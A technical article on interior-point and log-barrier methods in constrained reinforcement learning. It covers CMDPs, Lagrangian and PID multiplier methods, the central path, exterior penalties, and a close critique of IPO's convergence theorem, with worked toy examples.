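# Interior-point and log-barrier penalties in policy optimization

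## Reinforcement learning under a cost budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time, but reward alone often does not capture everything people want. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) gives the example of a mobile network whose operator wants to carry as much data as possible, while its users need the average delay to stay below a limit. Constrained reinforcement learning handles the second requirement by measuring a separate quantity, the cost, and capping its average. Interior-point methods are one family of algorithms for learning under such a cap. They add a logarithmic penalty, the log barrier, to the reward objective, and this penalty grows without bound as the policy's expected cost nears the cap. The penalty should keep the agent under the cap even during learning, but how well it does so is the main point of dispute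 about these methods.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step t an agent observes a state sₜ, picks an action aₜ, and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The agent's behaviour is a policy π, which gives each action a probability in each state; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network with parameters θ computes those probabilities. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. Two numbers then describe a policy, its expected return and its expected cost:

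J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation averages over the starting state, the agent's own random choices and the environment's. The agent has to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget. What remains of the budget is the margin:

b = d − J_C(π)

The margin is positive when a policy's cost is below the budget and negative when it is above. A policy with a positive margin is strictly feasible. If a problem has several constraints, each has its own cost, budget and margin, and a strictly feasible policy needs every margin to be positive.

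Notation and scaling vary between papers, which can confuse readers comparing their numbers. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write J_C for the expected discounted cost and d for its limit, while Liu and colleagues write ε for the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, call b the "cost budget" and multiply all their values by 1 − γ, so a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 when γ = 0.99. Benchmarks often limit the undiscounted cost of an episode instead. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds 1 to the undiscounted total but less than 0.007 to the discounted one.

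A minimal example has one state and one decision. The agent takes a risky action with probability p and a safe action otherwise. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The expected reward J_R and expected cost J_C therefore both equal p, and with a budget of d = 0.25 the margin is b = 0.25 − p. The best permitted policy is p = 0.25, where the margin is zero. In realistic tasks, the best policy also often uses the whole budget, since actions that increase reward tend to increase cost.

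An agent cannot observe its margin directly, so it estimates J_C by averaging cost over a batch of episodes, and the estimate is noisy. At p = 0.20 the true margin is 0.05, but about one in five batches of 20 episodes has an average cost above the budget of 0.25.

### Policy gradients, surrogates and clipping

In the toy problem anyone can read off the best p. In a real task J_R and J_C have no usable formula, and the agent has to work out from sampled episodes which way to move θ. Policy-gradient methods do this with an estimate of the slope of J_R:

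∇J_R = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here A is the advantage function, the expected return after taking action a in state s minus the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain the formula as making better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. In the toy problem the average reward is p, so the risky action has advantage 1 − p and the safe action −p, and the gradient pushes p upward whenever p is below 1. The cost advantage function, A_C, is defined the same way, with cost c in place of reward.

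An episode costs time and sometimes hardware, so algorithms want to take more than one step per batch. For that they need to predict how a new policy π would do from data that the current iterate π_k collected (an iterate is the policy held at one step of training). The usual predictor is the surrogate:

J(π) ≈ J(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_k(s, a) ]

The states s come from those that π_k visits and the actions a from π. The approximation lies in the states: a changed policy would visit different ones. It is accurate to first order near π_k and degrades further away. Achiam and colleagues bound the error and build on it an algorithm, CPO, which keeps the surrogate cost within d and limits the average divergence between successive policies to δ. Under those two conditions the true cost of the new policy is at most

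d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the overshoot allowed is about 1,400 times ε_C. The bound does shrink with the step, but it is far too loose to certify a particular update.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which most barrier methods for deep reinforcement learning build, restrains the step more crudely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_k(a | s) and stop the objective from improving once the ratio leaves a narrow band:

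L_clip(θ) = E[ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ], typically with ε = 0.2

Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped surrogates, clipping removes gains from a large policy change but never makes a loss look smaller. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the surrogate averaged −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with it.

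Clipping does not account for the budget, though. Suppose the toy agent starts at p = 0.20 and PPO optimises reward alone. Samples of the risky action stop pushing p up at 0.24, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Samples of the safe action keep pushing it up until that action's probability has fallen from 0.80 to 0.64, which puts p at 0.36. One round of updates can therefore take the agent from safely inside the limit to well over it.

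### The Lagrange-multiplier method

The usual way to bring the budget in is to charge for cost. The Lagrangian subtracts from the return a penalty proportional to the overrun, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 as its weight:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises when cost is above the budget and can fall when the policy is safely below it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition), then finding the best achievable L for each λ and taking the lowest of these values gives exactly the best return within budget.

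In the toy problem, L = (1 − λ)p + 0.25λ. For λ below 1 the best choice is p = 1, with value 1 − 0.75λ; for λ above 1 it is p = 0, with value 0.25λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where the value is 0.25, in agreement with the theorem. But at λ = 1 every p scores 0.25, so the optimal multiplier gives the agent no reason to pick p = 0.25 over p = 0.9. This is an instance of the warning in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy. L is also linear in λ for a given policy, so the exact best response of the multiplier is zero when the policy is under budget and the maximum allowed value when it is over. Yu and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

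Practical algorithms avoid jumping between extremes by moving both quantities in small steps. While the policy climbs the gradient of L, the multiplier follows

λ ← max( 0, λ + K_I · (J_C(π_k) − d) )

with a learning rate K_I. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is integral control, in the engineer's sense: λ is a running total of past overruns. That is why it reacts late. When cost first crosses the limit the total is still low, so cost keeps climbing. By the time cost has come back down to the limit, λ has only just reached its peak, and it drives the policy far below the budget before it unwinds.

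In the toy problem, let p change at rate 1 − λ, the slope of L, and let λ change at rate α(p − 0.25), with α a modest constant. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives p″ = −α(p − 0.25), the equation of a frictionless spring. An agent that starts at p = 0.10 with λ = 1, the equilibrium value of λ, therefore oscillates between p = 0.10 and p = 0.40 indefinitely. Its cost averages exactly 0.25 over a full cycle, but it spends half its time over budget.

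Stooke and colleagues show that curvature in the reward and the cost damps the oscillation, so real tasks have some damping, but often not enough. They trained PPO with a multiplier on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals past hazards, and saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in a majority of the environments. Convergence proofs do not rule this out, and they require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which can contribute to it. Raising the multiplier's learning rate, K_I, to 0.1 suppressed the oscillation but made the multiplier swing between extremes, and returns fell.

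Their remedy adds one term proportional to the current overrun and another that responds to rising cost. Together with the running total, these terms make a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. In the toy problem, the proportional term acts as the missing friction, and p settles at 0.25. On the DoggoGoal2 task, it reduced most oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 10⁻¹.

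Later papers had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering the derivative gain from 1 to 0.001 on a simulated car-pushing task raised the rate of violations from 51% to 99.8% and the average cost from 35 to 121. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 10⁻³, tracked the limits stably. All three papers propose rival methods, so their baselines may not show PID control at its best. Still, the dependence on tuning is hard to dismiss. Liu and colleagues had already cited the plain multiplier's sensitivity to its starting value and learning rate as part of their case for a log barrier, which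 computes the weight on cost from the current margin and keeps no running total.

### When the budget applies, and to what

Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two aims that the literature often conflates. Safe exploration means that every policy the agent runs during training meets the budget. Safe convergence requires this only of the final policy. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs safe exploration, but safe convergence may be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator. Under PPO, safe exploration applies only to the iterates π_k that collect data, since the intermediate parameter values within one round of updates never act in the environment. The oscillating toy agent achieves neither aim. With friction and a start at p = 0.50, it would achieve safe convergence but not safe exploration.

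Few proofs of safe exploration exist for constraints on expected cumulative cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify algorithms by whether they are proven safe during training, after convergence, or not at all. Among algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment under this kind of constraint, they list only DOPE as guaranteed safe during training. They list no guarantee of either kind for CPO or for IPO, the log-barrier method of Liu and colleagues. CPO does have a worst-case bound on its cost, but that bound allows the cost to exceed the budget.

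An expected cost is also an average over episodes, so a policy can meet the budget while exceeding it in some episodes. At p = 0.25 the toy agent meets its budget exactly, with a cost of 1 in a quarter of episodes on average and no cost in the rest. If the limit of 0.25 applied to each episode separately, the only permitted policy would be p = 0, which earns no reward. Wachi and colleagues describe seven formulations of the constraint, including limits on the cost of every episode, limits at every step, and limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The stricter formulations usually lead to less reward.

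The probability that an episode enters an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so an undiscounted budget of 0.01 on that expected number ensures that at most 1% of episodes enter an unsafe state. The converse does not hold, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. For example, an agent that enters an unsafe state in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for a hundred steps satisfies the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

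An average can conceal high-cost episodes, as the training data in *Saute RL* show. The paper's method lets the policy observe how much of the budget remains and aims to keep every episode within the limit. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, a trust-region algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier had a mean episode cost of 16.65, but one episode in ten cost 51 or more and one in a hundred cost 64 or more. The paper's method averaged 0.22, with a cost of zero even at the 99th percentile. A third algorithm, which directly penalises the worst outcomes, averaged 1.02 but had a 99th percentile of 39.

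## The logarithmic barrier and the central path

Fiacco and McCormick proposed the log barrier in the 1960s for general constrained optimisation, long before it was used in reinforcement learning. The standard modern account is in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*.

### From the ideal penalty to the barrier

An ideal penalty would be zero for every policy inside the budget and infinite for every policy outside it:

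I(b) = 0 if b ≥ 0, and −∞ if b < 0

Maximising J_R(π) + I(b) is the original problem in another form, because a policy over budget can never have the highest value. A gradient method can do nothing with it, though. Inside the budget the slope of the penalty is zero, so the agent gets no signal as it nears the limit, and at the limit the penalty jumps and has no slope. The log barrier is a differentiable approximation:

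maximise J_R(π) + η · log b, where η = 1/t

A problem with several budgets has one such term for each margin. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero, and a large t keeps the term small elsewhere. At a margin of 0.05, the term is −0.15 for t = 20 and −0.03 for t = 100, while the ideal penalty would be 0.

Since b = d − J_C(π), the gradient of b is −∇J_C, and the chain rule gives

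∇(J_R + η · log b) = ∇J_R − (η/b) · ∇J_C

The gradient of the Lagrangian is ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. The gradient of the barrier objective has η/b in place of λ, so η/b is called the implicit multiplier. In the risky-action example with η = 0.05, it is 0.2 when the agent never takes the risky action (p = 0), 1 at p = 0.20 and 5 at p = 0.24.

The example's objective, p + η · log(0.25 − p), has slope 1 − η/(0.25 − p). The slope is zero at p = 0.25 − η, which is the exact solution.

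| t | η | Best p | Return lost | Implicit multiplier at best p | Curvature η/b² at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

For t of 4 or less the barrier is so strong that the best p is 0.

The implicit multiplier at the optimum is 1 for every t in the table, which is also the optimal Lagrange multiplier. With λ fixed at 1, every p had the same value, but the barrier objective has a single best p because its weight on cost changes with p. Under gradient ascent on the barrier objective in very small steps from 0.10, p slows as it approaches 0.25 − η and stops there, whereas the agent with a learned multiplier swung between 0.10 and 0.40.

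At any fixed margin b, a larger t makes the barrier's gradient shallower, although *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a rival method, describes the drawback of a larger t as steeper gradients near the limit. At b = 0.05, the implicit multiplier is 1 for t = 20 and 0.2 for t = 100. But a larger t also moves the optimum closer to the limit, where the gradient changes faster. At p = 0.24 with t = 100, a move of 0.005 towards the limit doubles the weight on cost.

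### How much return the barrier gives up

In the example, the barrier lowers the return by exactly 1/t. In a convex problem, this is the most that each constraint can contribute to the loss, so with m constraints the loss is at most m/t. To prove this, let x describe the policy and range over a convex set, let J_R be concave in x, and let each cost J_Cᵢ be convex in x. Let x_t maximise J_R + (1/t) · Σᵢ log bᵢ, and write λᵢ = 1/(t·bᵢ) for the implicit multipliers at x_t.

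1. Because x_t is a maximum, ∇J_R(x_t) − Σᵢ λᵢ∇J_Cᵢ(x_t) = 0. (If x_t lies on the edge of the set, as p = 0 does, the condition is only that no permitted direction leads uphill, and the rest of the proof still works.)
2. The same expression is the gradient at x_t of the Lagrangian L(x) = J_R(x) − Σᵢ λᵢ(J_Cᵢ(x) − dᵢ), with the multipliers held fixed. This is the step that needs convexity. L is a concave function minus positive multiples of convex ones, so it is concave, and a concave function reaches its global maximum wherever its slope is zero. Therefore L(x) ≤ L(x_t) for every x.
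3. The best permitted solution x* is within every budget, so the terms that L subtracts are zero or negative there, and J_R(x*) ≤ L(x*) ≤ L(x_t).
4. At x_t each constraint adds λᵢbᵢ = 1/t to the Lagrangian, so L(x_t) = J_R(x_t) + m/t.

Together these give J_R(x*) − J_R(x_t) ≤ m/t. The bound does not depend on how many parameters the policy has or how steep the costs are.

Without convexity, the loss can be far larger than m/t. Suppose an agent can choose only policy A, with a return of 0.5 and no cost, or policy B, with a return of 1 and a cost of 0.25, which uses the whole budget of 0.25. B is the best permitted policy, but its margin is zero, so its barrier term is minus infinity for every t. The barrier solution is therefore always A, and the loss stays at 0.5 however large t is. If the agent can instead pick B with probability q at the start of each episode and A otherwise, the set of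 choices becomes convex. The barrier optimum is then q = 1 − 2/t, with a return of 1 − 1/t. With t = 20, the agent picks B nine times in ten and loses 0.05, which the bound allows. Liu and colleagues state the m/t bound for neural-network policies, but their proof infers a global optimum of the Lagrangian from a zero gradient without assuming convexity.

Step 4 also shows how much of the budget stays unused. At an exact optimum, the product of a constraint's multiplier and its margin is zero, because either the budget is used up or the multiplier is zero. At the barrier optimum, the product is η = 1/t, so the margin is η divided by the multiplier. If the risky action had a reward of 10 instead of 1, its multiplier would be 10, and the margin at t = 20 would be 0.005 instead of 0.05. The same η therefore leaves a smaller safety margin on a task with larger rewards. Changing the units of cost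 has no such effect, because multiplying the cost and its budget by 100 only adds the constant η · log 100 to the objective.

### The central path and the staged schedule

As t grows, the barrier solutions x_t trace out a curve called the central path. In the example, it runs from p = 0 towards p = 0.25. Boyd and Vandenberghe compare this to a particle that the objective pulls towards higher return while each constraint repels it. A linear constraint repels the particle with a force inversely proportional to its distance from the constraint boundary. The particle rests where the forces balance, and as t increases, the pull grows and the resting point moves along the path.

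The textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* describes choosing an acceptable loss ε, setting t = m/ε and solving only once as rarely if ever used, except perhaps for small problems with good starting points and modest accuracy. A single solve is difficult because the usual solver, Newton's method, fits a parabola to the objective from its slope and curvature at the current point and jumps to the top of the parabola. This works only if the curvature changes little over the jump, and near the limit the barrier's curvature changes very fast. In the example, an agent at p = 0.20 with t = 10,000 has a slope of 0.998 and a curvature of 0.04, so Newton's method would raise p by about 25, although p can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches the limit.

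The classical method therefore lowers the barrier weight in stages:

1. Start from a strictly feasible point and a moderate t.
2. Maximise the barrier objective for that t, starting from the current point.
3. Stop if m/t is below the tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise multiply t by a factor μ greater than 1 and return to step 2.

Each solution is a good starting point for the next stage. With t starting at 10 and μ = 10, the example passes through p = 0.15, 0.24 and 0.249. A larger μ means fewer but harder stages. The total work changes little for μ between about 3 and 100, and Boyd and Vandenberghe give 10 or 20 as typical values. They suggest choosing the first t so that m/t is about as large as the loss at the starting point. In one of their examples, a linear problem with 100 constraints and 50 variables, eight increases in t with μ = 10 reduce the guaranteed bound on the loss from 100 to one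 millionth. In practice such problems need only tens of Newton steps in total.

Every point that the classical method accepts satisfies the constraints, but only because the computer can check a step before taking it. Suppose t increases from 20 to 100 in the example, and the method starts from the solution for t = 20, which is p = 0.20. At t = 100, the slope at this point is 0.8 and the curvature is 4, so Newton's method proposes a step of 0.2, to p = 0.40. The program evaluates the objective at p = 0.40 without running that policy. The logarithm is undefined there, so the program halves the step. It rejects 0.30 and 0.25 in the same way and accepts 0.225.

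Before running a new policy, a reinforcement-learning agent can check it only against the surrogate's estimate. A guarantee that holds at every step of the classical algorithm therefore may not hold during training, even though the objective contains the same logarithm. The central path is still useful as a design idea, and Milosevic and colleagues built their algorithm to stay close to it.

### Why a constrained decision process is convex only in the right variables

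The m/t bound applies to constrained decision processes with finitely many states and actions if x stands for how often the agent does each thing. Define the state-action frequency

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Return and cost are then weighted sums, J_R = Σ ρ(s, a)·r(s, a)/(1 − γ) and likewise for J_C, and both are linear in ρ. The frequencies have to be non-negative, and in every state the flow in has to equal the flow out:

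Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(s₀ = s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. These conditions are linear too, so the whole problem is a linear programme, and every linear programme is convex. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. With a log barrier on each of the m cost budgets, the best ρ has a return within m/t of the optimum.

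The set of policies that meet the budget need not be convex in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent enters a corridor with probability p₁ and, once inside, takes a risky action with probability p₂, at a cost of 1. Without discounting, the expected cost is p₁·p₂. If the budget is 0.25, the policies (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both meet it exactly, but the policy halfway between them, (0.625, 0.625), exceeds it with a cost of about 0.39. Averaging how often the two policies enter the corridor and take the risky action instead gives an agent that enters 62.5% of the time and takes the risky action 25% of the time, so p₂ = 0.4 and the cost is exactly 0.25.

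A neural network takes the problem further from the convex case. Its parameters θ change the probabilities in many states at once, averaging two settings of θ does not simply average their behaviour, and the network may be unable to represent some policies. Milosevic and colleagues note that the linear programme is not applicable with function approximation, and that the constraint surface is typically curved and nonconvex in policy space. A point where the barrier objective has zero slope may then be only a local optimum, so step 2 of the proof fails.

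*Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem with Log Barrier Function* (Lee, Yang and Park, 2026) applies the barrier to a different linear programme, for ordinary decision processes without a cost budget. Its unknowns are the values Q(s, a) of taking each action in each state, and its constraints are the inequalities that Q must satisfy to be an upper bound on what the agent can achieve. The barrier weight divided by each margin again approximates a multiplier, and here the exact multipliers are the frequencies with which the optimal policy visits each combination of state, action and next action. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error in Q that are both proportional to η. This barrier is easier to use than one on a cost budget, because a strictly feasible start always exists (every Q(s, a) can begin slightly above the highest possible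 return) and violating an inequality during the calculation causes no harm.

### Exterior penalties

An exterior penalty leaves a policy alone until it goes over budget:

maximise J_R(π) − κ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

Unlike a log barrier, it has a value for every policy, so training can start anywhere. It can also give exactly the right answer with a finite coefficient κ. In a convex problem with some strictly feasible policy, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original one if κ is greater than the optimal multiplier λ*. Milosevic and colleagues prove it in one line. For any policy π̄ that is over budget,

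J_R(π̄) − κ(J_C(π̄) − d) < J_R(π̄) − λ*(J_C(π̄) − d) ≤ J_R(π*)

The first inequality holds because κ > λ* and the overrun is positive. The second holds because the optimal policy π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. So no policy that exceeds the budget can be a solution.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) brought this penalty to PPO and gives the condition as κ ≥ λ*. The risky-action example, where λ* = 1, shows that equality is not enough, because with κ = 1 every p from 0.25 to 1 has the same value, 0.25. With κ = 2 the value falls as soon as p passes 0.25, so 0.25 is the only solution. With κ = 0.5 the best choice is p = 1.

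A finite coefficient is sufficient because the penalty has a corner at the limit. If the overrun is squared instead, the objective p − κ(p − 0.25)² peaks at p = 0.25 + 1/(2κ), which is over budget for every finite κ. Zeng and Zhang (2018), in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, warn that exterior penalties often approach the permitted region only as the coefficient grows without bound, which is true of the squared penalty but not of the one with a corner.

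In practice nobody knows λ* in advance, and setting κ too high is also a problem because, as Zhang and colleagues show, the worst-case error from using old data grows in proportion to κ. An exact penalty also has its optimum right on the limit, and it doesn't push the policy back until the policy has crossed that limit. A barrier pushes back earlier, so the policy settles inside the budget but loses some return.

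### Other methods called barriers

Control barrier functions share a name with the log barrier but are defined on states rather than policies. An engineer chooses a function h, such as a robot's distance from a wall, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, a filter checks the policy's proposed action and, if necessary, changes it as little as possible to keep h from falling too fast. One version requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step. With a fraction of 0.9, a robot one metre from the wall must stay at least 0.9 metres away after one step and 0.81 metres away after two. If an action that satisfies the condition always exists, a robot that starts in a safe state never enters an unsafe one, however badly trained its policy is.

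That is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost, but it requires the function h and a model of how actions change it, whereas a log barrier needs only sampled costs. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters a humanoid robot's actions during simulated training and adds a safety term to its reward, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. The robot then runs without the filter. The formal guarantee applies to the filtered system, and the evidence for the unfiltered policy comes from tests in which the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs.

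Zeng and Zhang's PPO-B, by contrast, uses a real logarithmic barrier to limit the size of the policy change. It adds μ · log(δ − D) to the surrogate, where D measures how far the new policy is from the old one. The problem has no cost function or budget. Each update starts strictly feasible because D is zero before it begins. PPO-B finished with a higher average reward than PPO on 34 of 49 Atari games. The tested version sets μ = 1 and δ = 0.5 and takes D to be the squared difference between the square roots of an action's new and old probabilities. These settings limit policy change only loosely, since an action's probability could go from 0.1 to 1 in one update with D still at 0.47.

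## Interior-point policy optimization

Liu and colleagues put the logarithmic barrier on cost itself. Their algorithm, interior-point policy optimization (IPO), appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at the AAAI conference in 2020. It adds one barrier term per budget to PPO's clipped objective:

L_IPO(θ) = L_clip(θ) + (1/t) · Σᵢ log(dᵢ − J_Cᵢ(π_θ))

IPO's main advantage over CPO is simplicity. CPO needs second derivatives and is hard to apply with several constraints, whereas IPO needs only first derivatives and one more logarithmic term for each added constraint.

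### One round of training

IPO repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy π_k for N episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Compute from these the advantage of each action and the average cost under each constraint.
3. Move θ along the gradient of L_IPO with a first-order optimiser such as Adam, and return to step 1 with the new policy.

The barrier weight and the clipping range stay fixed throughout training. The pseudocode does not check whether the new policy is within budget before collecting the next batch. It also does not handle batches whose average cost is over budget, where the logarithm is undefined, although a randomly initialised policy can start over budget.

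### Estimating the cost gradient

Step 3 needs the slope of the barrier term, and the paper does not explain how to get it. Step 2 produces J_C(π_k) as a plain number, say 0.20. That number doesn't change with θ, so the logarithm of d minus the number has no gradient. An implementation has to predict how cost will change as the policy changes, and the natural predictor is the surrogate, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages:

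J_C(π_θ) ≈ J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ρ · A_C(s, a) ]

Here ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), which trains walking robots with a modified IPO, puts this expression inside the logarithm. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024), which builds a method with a changing budget on top of IPO, does the same. The prediction requires a cost advantage for every constraint, and therefore another neural network to estimate future cost. The walking robots have more than ten constraints, so the 2023 paper uses one network with an output for each.

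Two programs with the same t can have barriers of very different strength, partly because of the factor 1/(1 − γ). PPO's clipped objective averages advantages over time steps, so it measures changes in return at 1 − γ times the scale of J_R, but the cost inside the logarithm is not scaled down. A weight of 1/t in L_IPO is therefore equivalent to a barrier weight of 1/((1 − γ)t) when the objective is J_R itself. With t = 20 and γ = 0.99, that is 5 instead of 0.05. Ma and colleagues include the factor in their derivation but omit it from their pseudocode, which makes both the predicted change in cost and the weight on cost 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99. The walking-robot paper also standardises each advantage before computing gradients, so the weight on cost depends on how much the advantages vary in that batch as well as on the margin.

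The effect of the clip also depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. Liu and colleagues' pseudocode shows one step, before which every ratio ρ equals 1, so the clip has no effect. It matters only if the program reuses the batch for several steps, as PPO normally does. Even then, the clip covers only the reward part of the objective. Once the clip removes the reward term's incentive to move further from π_k, the barrier term can still push the policy further if the predicted cost keeps falling. Zhang and colleagues also clip the ratio in the cost term, and list this among the differences between their exterior-penalty method and IPO.

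The version of IPO in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, contains no logarithm. It computes the implicit multiplier from the batch's average cost,

w = κ / (d − J_C)

where κ plays the part of 1/t. If w is negative or above a preset maximum, the program sets it to the maximum. It then gives PPO the combined advantage (A − w·A_C)/(1 + w). This has the right gradient at the start of an update, and it also works when the policy is over budget. But w stays constant while the policy moves, whereas the slope of a logarithm rises as the predicted margin shrinks.

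In the risky-action example, starting from p = 0.20 with t = 100 and exact estimates, the objective for that batch peaks at p = 0.24 if the surrogate is inside the logarithm. With a constant w of 0.2, the combined advantage of the risky action is still positive, so PPO raises p just as it would for reward alone until the clip stops it, at up to 0.36. The agent ends the update over budget even though its weight on cost was correct at the beginning. The formula in OmniSafe's documentation, *Penalty Function Algorithms*, matches neither version. It subtracts κ·J_C/(d − J_C), whose slope in J_C is κ·d/(d − J_C)², which grows much faster near the limit than the slope of a logarithm.

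### What Theorem 1 assumes

Liu and colleagues support the method with one theorem, which bounds the gap between the optimal value of the constrained problem and the IPO objective by m/t for m constraints, provided that "the optimal policy is strictly feasible". The proof has the same structure as the convex one in the previous section but omits some of the conditions.

The bound is stated for the IPO objective, which includes the logarithm, but the proof compares only the reward parts. The logarithm can be a large negative number. In the risky-action example with t = 20, the objective at its best point is 0.20 + 0.05 · log 0.05, or about 0.05. This is 0.20 below the optimal value of 0.25, a gap four times the stated bound. The reward parts are 0.20 and 0.25, so the bound of 0.05 holds for them.

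The condition of strict feasibility is also ambiguous. Boyd and Vandenberghe assume that some strictly feasible point exists and, separately, that the problem attains its optimum. Liu and colleagues combine these assumptions by assuming that the barrier objective has an optimal θ* with positive margins. Any such θ* must have positive margins, since the logarithm is otherwise undefined, but θ* may not exist. In the example, the best p is 0 when t is 4 or less, and a network that outputs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can approach 0 but never reach it. If "the optimal policy" instead meant the solution of the original problem, the theorem would exclude most cases of interest, because that policy typically uses its whole budget, leaving no margin.

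The proof sets the gradient to zero at θ*, but PPO's clipped objective has corners where it has no gradient, and the optimum can be at one of them. In an update that starts at p = 0.20, the slope of the clipped objective drops from 1 to 0.2 at p = 0.24, and that corner is the optimum for every t between 100 and 500. This is a small gap in the proof, since the convex proof also works for objectives with corners.

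The serious gap is the missing assumption of convexity. Without convexity, a point where the Lagrangian has zero gradient need not be its maximum. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it takes a risky action in two states in a row, and only the first risky action has a cost. Its network cannot tell the two states apart, so it takes the risky action with the same probability x in both. The return is then x² and the cost is x. With a budget of 0.5 and t = 12.5, the barrier objective x² + 0.08 · log(0.5 − x) has its maximum at x = 0.4, where the implicit multiplier is 0.8. The Lagrangian with that multiplier, x² − 0.8(x − 0.5), also has zero slope at x = 0.4, but that point is its minimum. The best return within the budget is 0.25 and the return at x = 0.4 is 0.16, so the loss is 0.09, which exceeds the bound of 1/t = 0.08.

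The argument can be repaired for a single update by replacing the true cost with the surrogate and optimizing over the action probabilities in each state instead of θ. The predicted cost is then linear in these probabilities, and the clipped objective is concave. (For a positive advantage, the objective rises with the ratio up to 1 + ε and then stays flat. For a negative one, it is flat up to 1 − ε and then falls.) The m/t bound then holds as long as the policy can set its probabilities in each state independently. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for one constraint and a limit on policy change, but they too state it for a parametrised policy without addressing convexity.

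Even a valid bound would apply to the clipped objective for one batch of data and not to the return. Ma and colleagues work out what it implies for the return. After one update that solves the barrier problem exactly, the return can be lower than before by at most

1/((1 − γ)t) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_R / (1 − γ)²

The second term has the same form as the overshoot in CPO's cost bound, with the reward advantage in place of the cost advantage, and it is similarly loose. With γ = 0.99 and t = 100, the first term alone is 1. Both terms accumulate over successive updates, so the result does not show that the final policy is within m/t of the best one. Theorem 1 also does not bound the true cost of any policy the agent runs during training.

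### A fixed barrier weight

IPO keeps t fixed throughout training, whereas the classical method for linear programmes described in Vandenberghe's *Barrier method* (2013) increases it step by step. In the example with t = 20, the agent would therefore stay at p = 0.20. Milosevic and colleagues call this shift away from the original solution "bias" and note that it can lower the reward.

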